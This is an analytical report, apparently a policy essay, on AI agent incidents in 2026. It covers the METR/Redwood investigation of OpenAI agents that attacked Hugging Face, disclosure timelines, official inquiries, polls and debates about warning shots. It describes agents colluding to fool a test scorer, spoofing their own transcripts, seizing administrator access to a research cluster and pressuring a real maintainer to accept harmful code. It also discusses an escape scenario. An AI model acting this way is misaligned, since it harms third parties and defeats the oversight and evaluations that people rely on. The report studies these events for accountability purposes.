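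Companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. An employee who published a model's weights or details of an unrepaired flaw could cause the harm that a warning is meant to prevent. That risk is a good reason to send people to a regulator first, as SB 53 does, but it doesn't justify a contract that stops them from contacting one.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers even when no law was broken, and prevent companies from using contracts to remove these rights. Judging by Merken and Scarcella's survey of federal rules, it had not become law by mid-September 2026.

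### What investors must be told

Securities law can force companies to disclose some of this information. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement describing the main risks to its business. It can be liable to investors for a misleading statement or omission even if the mistake was innocent.

A company can also get into legal trouble by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and kept quiet until The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

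Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June, before it knew about any of its models' breaches. The public version, filed in late October, has 93 pages of risk factors (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The filing discloses that four of the company's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information (NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*).

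Anthropic also warns in the filing that the liability limits in its contracts may not hold up against claims over autonomous agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It therefore told investors plainly that the incidents could cost it money, which companies seldom volunteer in a safety report.

But these disclosure rules protect investors, so they are a poor substitute for a duty to report. The four-day rule for public companies covers only threats to a company's own systems or data. Gemini's break-ins harmed other companies' security and were probably too small to affect Alphabet's share price. Google could therefore keep them confidential for seven weeks without clearly breaking that rule.

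## Who investigates, and can outsiders check the company's account?

A company that discloses an incident chooses which events to describe and which records to release. In the Hugging Face case, only one group of outsiders has published findings based on OpenAI's internal logs. The group was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, so its approval is a weaker check.

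### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July, and the three investigators started work that evening. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back on 5 and 15 August, after they had raised questions about the data, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let it use its models for the analysis free of charge, which METR estimates was worth about $400,000.

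The investigators had seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) dated from 7 July or later. Although the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July both fell within the formal period, none of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known or decided.

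On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. This was an improvement, because a search for signs of intrusion tends to miss behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

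They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not retrieve data themselves or run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but METR would have had little reason to volunteer the statement if it were untrue.

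OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. This last figure is the most worrying because it suggests that joining was normal for agents in contact with the group. But these agents were not typical, since most had found the board while looking for ways to cheat.

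### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR found a stranger motive for the attack than the one usually given, which is that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (The Decoder) and *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) both give the usual explanation.

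In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't think they could use this method, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately.

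The agents therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fake a legitimate success. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might give them clues. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers.

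If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by guarding the answers better. Designing a test is harder when agents already have the answers and want to disguise how they got them, because they can investigate any uncertainty about the scoring. METR's finding also makes the case for deception under California's SB 53 somewhat stronger than the agents' openness in their written reasoning suggests, because they were writing about how to mislead a scorer that they believed their developer was running. Still, in the cases METR saw, they meant to fool the scorer and not a person.

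METR describes this as the main motive, but not the only one. The two explanations also overlap, because records of other runs might have contained both solutions and clues about scoring.

### Altered transcripts

The agents' attempts to fool the scorer also damaged the evidence. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

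The investigators looked for subtler changes and found none. They argue that if agents had learned to alter records without leaving a trace, the transcripts would probably also contain some partly successful attempts. This argument is sensible, but the search missed some alterations the investigators already knew about, including those by the agent that set up the main board. METR therefore could not rule out that it had overlooked more sophisticated changes.

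The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw no attempt succeed. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions over the system that held the board. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

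Hugging Face's own logs are valuable because OpenAI did not supply them. According to The Decoder, they recorded about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Both the logs and the transcripts show that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. Comparing the two action by action would be the best way to find out whether the transcripts omit anything.

### A model from the incident as analyst

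Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

The investigators gave most of this reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make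 clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR noticed no lies from Sol, but was not confident that it would have caught them. The investigators rewrote their instructions to Sol and checked what they could by hand, which was difficult because Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

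Checking Sol's results against those of a model from a different family would have helped. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, but the investigators could perhaps have run an openly available model on OpenAI's computers and compared the two models' results on a random sample of transcripts.

Sol's biases matter more for some findings than for others. The figure of 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts that the text search returned, so it hardly depends on Sol's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on how Sol classified the agents' behaviour. The finding about motive depends most on interpretation, though excerpts that the investigators read themselves give it some support.

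### Who set the terms

Critics mostly accept METR's findings and object to what it could not examine. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a large group of linked computers. As Platformer pointed out, the investigation did not cover this incident, and OpenAI gave few details of its own. The investigators also could not assess how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

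Peter Wildeford argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to Fortune (2026). He compared the investigation to an air-crash inquiry that starts after somebody has destroyed the wreckage and gives investigators only days to read the evidence. The wreckage comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI says it deactivated, encrypted and restricted the internal model, which implies that the model still exists. Someone with the authority to demand access could still examine it.

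US Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

The best reply is that OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily. No law required this when OpenAI and METR agreed terms, and METR would have had no access if it had refused them. OpenAI also extended the visits twice, gave the investigators over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them publish findings that embarrassed it. METR called this an excellent precedent. If the reaction to such openness is mostly hostile, other companies may decide not to invite outside investigators.

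This is a good reason for METR to have accepted, but it does not make the investigation more complete. It also points to a conflict of interest that METR acknowledged. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on companies for future invitations will face this pressure, however honest they are.

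### METR's proposal

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of how AI incidents should be investigated. It said AI companies should log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. In a May report, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

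According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish what had happened and then trace the agents' motives back to their training. If they found, for example, that training had rewarded similar behaviour, they could judge whether the company's planned changes would address the cause. They would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or recreate the test environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

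The investigation at OpenAI was a narrow first investigation of this kind. Nobody independent is known to have carried out the longer one.

Such an investigation also depends on the company keeping the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), published before these incidents, recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Unless the law required this, developers could decide after an incident which requests to grant.

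### What an air-accident investigator could have done

Wildeford's comparison is worth taking further, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has most of the powers that METR lacked.

| | NTSB, after an air accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The law requires an investigation | OpenAI invited them |
| Scope | The board decides, and can widen it | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI |
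| Evidence | The operator must preserve wreckage, recorders and records, and the board can take custody | Data that OpenAI supplied |
| Witnesses | The board can compel sworn testimony and hold public hearings | Nine researchers spoke to them at OpenAI |
| Publication | The board writes and publishes the report; companies can comment | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Time | Usually one to two years, with a preliminary report after about a month | Six days on site, with a report 28 days after the agreement |
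| Lawsuits | Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages | No special protection |

The power to question witnesses under oath would have mattered most. An investigator with that power could have asked the on-call staff why they advised letting the test continue on 27 June, and asked executives to say who approved the restart. An investigator could also have taken custody of the internal model and tested whether it behaved the same way again, an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot rerun a crash.

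OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for several of its redactions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, replied that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies behind them also protect intellectual property, according to the institute. The NTSB's rules support her argument. The board normally protects trade secrets, but it can publish one if public safety requires it, after giving the owner a chance to comment.

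When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates an aircraft accident, airlines and manufacturers provide technical experts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the companies do not write the conclusions. An AI investigator would need the same kind of help from AI companies. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, so people have less reason to hide things from it.

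A two-year investigation would be too slow for AI, because the company may have replaced the model several times before it ends. METR published within 44 days of the end of the attack. A new investigator should publish its first report as quickly and take longer to examine the causes.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may receive access to intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This could give METR much deeper access than it had in the summer, and evaluators who already know a company's systems could investigate an incident faster. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual-property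 reasons, according to Inc. Russia.

The agreements could also create a new conflict of interest. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring during its largest reinforcement learning run. If an agent escaped from that run unnoticed, METR would be a poor choice to investigate, because it might have to criticise its own assessment.

### The official inquiries

Congress has asked many questions but has published few answers. Members of the House asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

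Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to Altman on 9 September. He asked 16 questions, including why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble, and wanted answers and documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he complained about METR's lack of access to the internal model and about OpenAI's redactions. No public reply, subpoena or hearing appears to have followed.

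Hawley cited METR's report when he accused OpenAI of knowingly letting its agents continue. But MeriTalk pointed out that METR had not examined what OpenAI knew. The main evidence for his accusation is OpenAI's own technical report, so even a hostile inquiry still relies heavily on what the company chooses to admit.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of its models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to both senators by pointing to the company's investigation and published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

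The Federal Trade Commission has stronger investigative powers. It had been investigating AI companies since the summer, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission wants documents about incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, and plans to seek testimony from top executives. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the executives could have to testify before Congress. This is probably a mistake, because these demands require testimony to the commission, not Congress. The commission has not published any findings, and it often keeps evidence confidential unless it brings a case. Because its inquiry concerns consumer protection, it may never explain why the agents behaved as they did.

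California has produced the most new information. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. He says OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter about events that were already public and did not hand over the documents he had requested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had told the public about only 27 of those cases.

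Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. No court has tested any of this, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent, has dealt constructively with his office and is being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The lawsuit may settle some factual disputes, because each side can ask the judge to make the other produce documents and can question witnesses under oath. But it could take years, and a settlement might leave much of the evidence private.

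Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October under consumer protection laws, and the European AI Office is conducting its own investigation. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She has not named the banks or the other companies. Her office is collecting access logs from the banks, which would let it check an AI company's account against records the company did not provide.

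## How does the public find out, and how does it react?

The public cannot force a company to release its logs, so it learns of an incident only when somebody discloses it. In 2026 the first disclosures came from six kinds of source: a victim (Hugging Face), the company that built the model, a journalist whose question prompted a confirmation (Google), an outside research group (Transluce), a government (Australia) and an official tester (UK AISI).

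Sometimes two organizations disclosed incidents on the same day. On 25 September, OpenAI said its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to the Associated Press.

The table lists the main cases, starting with those that became public soonest after the event. A range means at least one date is not known exactly.

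| Case | Occurred | Detected | Affected party told | Public | Route | Days from detection to public | Days from first action to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by the victim | Already knew | 16 July | Victim | 3–5 | 5 |
| OpenAI's role in that break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Company | 1 | 10 |
| UK AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August | Official tester | 7 | 10 |
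| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | Company | 11 | 83 |
| Three Anthropic break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Company | 6 | 91–120 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Government | At least 43 | 98 |
| Three Google break-ins | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | Journalist's question | About 50 | 110–140 |
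| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May, 9 June | Unknown | 28 September | 28 September | Research group | Unknown | 123 |
| Visa applications | May, August | Late September | 8 October | By 9 October | Company | About 14 | 131–161 |
| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | Unknown | 9 September | Company | 9–39 | 221–251 |
| OpenAI break-in during Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August | Company | 6 | Unknown |
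| Meta break-in | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | 5 August | Company, on the day of a press report | About 7–14 | Unknown |

The public found out fastest when the victim announced the incident, but only one victim did so. Most of the others had noticed nothing. Companies that found an incident in their own records usually published within about two weeks. OpenAI took one day, or 56 days if counted from the sighting in May.

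The last column shows that the public learned of each incident either within 10 days of the first action or at least 83 days after it. In the quick cases, somebody detected the activity within days. In the slow ones, such as the police tip, most of the delay usually came before detection. Even in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia, 55 of the 98 days had passed by the time OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. Better monitoring would therefore have shortened the delays more than a stricter publication deadline.

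Journalists and governments appear in the table because a company had not spoken first, so their cases start with a delay. The table therefore doesn't show that they are slow. The rows are also not independent, since five of them come from the same contractor's configuration mistake.

The table leaves out undisclosed incidents, so it probably understates how long companies take to disclose them. If a company found an incident on 1 October and took 100 days to announce it, nobody could add the case until January. If the allegations in the California attorney general's lawsuit are right, about two-thirds of OpenAI's cases were not on any public list when he sued.

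Companies are now searching their old records for missed cases. In September Anthropic said it had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the four break-ins again and no other case as severe. The false police tip, a less serious case, turned up later the same month.

### UK AISI reports on itself

UK AISI is the only public body in the table that had to report an incident in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to retrieve protected data from them. To measure what the models could do, it had switched on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

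On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The team running the test began checking the agent's activity within minutes. When the team saw that the agent was acting against a real software project, the institute declared a security incident. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By comparison, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin halting their runs on 19 July.

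AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The agents had tried to deceive real people to complete the task, in the worst case by pressing the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but conceded that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on an alert person.

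Before publishing its report, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the project. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. The institute published the report on 4 August, the same day OpenAI announced its own break-in, which had happened during Irregular's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered both.

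In the report, AISI is unusually frank about its mistakes. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It did not monitor the test as it ran, so the agents were active for up to three days before general security monitoring caught them. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI did not use this as an excuse, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

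AISI said in August that it could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its targets were real. It promised further analysis, began discussing an independent review with METR, and searched its archive for similar cases. AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by then, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The follow-up came on 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) calls it a joint review, but *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic each published their own analysis. AISI found that Mythos 5 carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged it might cause harm. Its written reasoning also frequently treated real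 targets as simulated, which gave it a justification for continuing.

Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The replays started from a moment chosen because an attack was close, so the 83% does not mean that the model attacks strangers in most tests. All the models faced similar conditions, though, so the gap between them suggests that the test alone was not to blame. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

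The institute's August report has held up well. It included numbers, dates and the institute's own errors, and it left open the question of what the model believed. The institute answered more of that question 80 days later. Anthropic's July post on its own break-ins came out just as quickly, but its explanation of the models' behaviour did not hold up under closer examination.

Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AI companies can benefit from seeming to have built something formidable, but the way these incidents became public doesn't fit that explanation well. Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew whose model was responsible, Google said nothing until a newspaper asked, and a government institute gains little by admitting that it supervised a test poorly.

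### What the polls can show

Measuring how the incidents changed opinion would require polls that asked similar samples the same question shortly before and shortly after July. The closest match is from Quinnipiac University, which asks Americans whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm, up from 44% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. The figure was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

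The big rise came before the incidents, and there was no measurable change during the months when they happened. This is decent evidence that public opinion of AI didn't suddenly collapse. It is weaker evidence that people didn't care, because a question about daily life may not measure concern about the incidents. Someone could be alarmed that agents broke into Hugging Face and still expect AI to help with their tax return.

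In a second series of polls, Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since it first asked in March, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. The August figure was 36%. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. The August poll also came after OpenAI's admission, so the rise from August to September can't show how July's events affected opinion.

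Two academic surveys came close to providing a clean test of the public's reaction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults that ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before the admission. It will be a good baseline if the centre repeats its questions. The other survey, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), ran from 5 July to 1 August, so its combined results mix people interviewed before and after the news. The researchers could split the responses at 21 July and compare the two groups, provided that early and late respondents were otherwise similar.

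Other polls taken in the autumn describe a worried public without showing what worried it:

- Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.
- A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
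- An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

Even a large rise in concern would have been hard to attribute to the break-ins, because many Americans already feared losing control of AI and had since heard other news about its risks. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 67% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. By mid-September 2026, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of respondents in that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were themselves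 calling for a slowdown.

No published study appears to have measured how the press covered the incidents or how markets responded. A market study would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most serious cases, had no publicly traded shares that summer. Researchers could compare Alphabet's and Meta's share prices with the wider market on the days their incidents became public, but those incidents were small relative to the companies' other business.

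### A record number of reports

The number of incidents that ordinary users report is another possible measure of what happened that summer. The Loss of Control Observatory, which UK AISI funds, collects public posts on X about AI systems that lied, ignored instructions or got around a requirement for human approval. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which relays findings shared with The Guardian. Most had not caused significant harm, and many would be too minor to count strictly as loss of control.

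A report reaches the observatory only if an AI system misbehaves, a user notices, and the user posts about it, so the count rises if any of the three becomes more common. If misbehaviour rose by 25% and the share of cases that people posted about rose by 50%, the count would rise by 87.5%. If that share doubled, the count would double with no change in misbehaviour. More people using agents would also raise the count, even if each agent behaved as well as before.

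One would expect people to post more in July, because after Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission, a user whose coding agent had ignored an instruction had reason to think others would be interested.

June was also rather quiet, so part of the near-doubling in July was a return to normal. The observatory had counted more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, or about 200 a month, but only around 160 in June.

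Daily figures could help show whether reports rose because people were paying more attention or because agents were misbehaving more often. If reports had continued at June's rate of about five a day until 20 July, the last 11 days of the month would have had to average about 18 a day to bring the total to 300. A jump of that size just after OpenAI's admission would suggest that attention drove the increase, while a steady climb from the start of July would suggest another cause, such as a new model or heavier use. Dating each report by when the agent misbehaved would be better still, because news may prompt people to post about old cases.

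The observatory's researchers say that posts on X give only a partial picture, and they want companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. They also report that a growing proportion of cases involve more severe deception. That may be better evidence of a change in behaviour than the total number of cases, because extra attention would probably bring in many trivial complaints and lower the proportion of severe ones. However, news about deceptive agents may also encourage people to look for deception and to describe what they find as deceptive.

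### Panic and indifference

Officials who hesitate to warn the public sometimes fear that people will panic or stop listening. Research on disasters gives more support to the fear that people will stop listening.

People in danger usually behave better than officials expect. *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) examined accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the 2005 London bombings, and found that selfish behaviour was rare and people commonly helped each other. People also seldom flee as soon as they are warned, because they tend to look for confirmation first by checking other sources and asking those around them what they are going to do.

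In January 2018 a false alert told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. Many people were terrified. But US public health researchers who studied Twitter posts found that people had spent much of that time trying to work out whether the alert was true and passing on information. After the correction, people posted angrily, complained that they had not known what to do, and expressed mistrust of the authorities, and the lasting harm was that the next alert would be less credible.

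Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, so false alarms probably do some damage, though they don't seem to make people ignore warnings altogether.

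In the incidents of 2026, the agents did break into other people's systems but caused little harm, so research on near-misses is a closer guide than research on false alarms. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who had escaped a disaster became more willing to take risks if they thought of the event as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful if they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened.

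Companies and testers have described their incidents in both reassuring and worrying terms. Anthropic's statement that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact" is reassuring, while UK AISI's remark about the narrow margin gives readers a reason to worry about the next incident. Both may be accurate, but people who hear only reassurance after each incident could reasonably conclude that escaped agents are harmless.

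Before the incidents, many American voters feared AI, but few considered it a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is a harsh reading, because a voter may fear extinction and still put the cost of living first, expecting it to affect them sooner and thinking politicians can do more about it. The autumn polls showed broad support for safety rules, but supporting a rule when a pollster mentions it is much easier than choosing a candidate because of it. Repeating Jain's question about the most important issues would better test whether the summer changed voters' priorities.

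People who hear a tornado warning know to go to the basement, but the announcements of AI incidents in 2026 gave most people nothing to do. In 2002 the United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert that also came without instructions for the public. The level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and the government replaced the system in 2011 after years of complaints that it was too vague to act on.

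UK AISI partly avoided this by addressing the people who could act. It advised organisations to check outside code carefully, get the security basics right and join a free government service that warns of cyber threats. A software maintainer can follow that advice the same day. For everyone else, the most useful information in a public notice is probably whether the agent is still active, whether it reached their data, and when the next update will come.

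## Have the warnings of 2026 slowed AI development?

Unlike most of the public, AI companies and governments could slow development in response to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and delayed one release. Each training pause lasted days or weeks and ended once the company thought its safeguards were strong enough. No major developer is known to have adopted a slower pace as a lasting policy, although many of these companies' leaders now say they want development to be slower.

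### Two predictions

Researchers had argued for years about what a warning shot would do. Optimists predicted that a limited disaster would frighten companies and governments into restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which disputes this, calls it the "Chernobyl moment" theory and cites Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. A pseudonymous writer, lc, defended a version of it in 2022 in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. Opponents had pointed to Covid-19, which killed millions of people without making governments take pandemics much more seriously, but lc called that argument strained.

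Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, gave the clearest statement of the opposite prediction in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagines a company whose AI systems already do most of its research. One night the staff catch a system trying to hack the controls on the computers it runs on, in ways that make little sense unless it is trying to escape. His case that the company might well carry on goes roughly like this:

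1. The attempt convinces the staff who already feared an escape, and they needed the least convincing.
2. Their sceptical colleagues have another explanation. Models do many strange things and have read countless stories about AIs that escape, so a single attempt could be imitation or a glitch.
3. Engineers can train the model not to repeat what they caught. If the behaviour stops, they can't easily tell whether the model has changed or has become more careful.
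4. Switching the system off would cost a fortune and let rivals overtake the company. Government officials would have the same worry about China.
5. Leaders who are unsure what they have seen therefore have strong reasons to patch the problem and continue.

Shlegeris concluded that developers should work out how to use models safely even when they suspect those models of plotting against them.

A company could also treat a disaster as a reason to develop AI faster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then say that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics.

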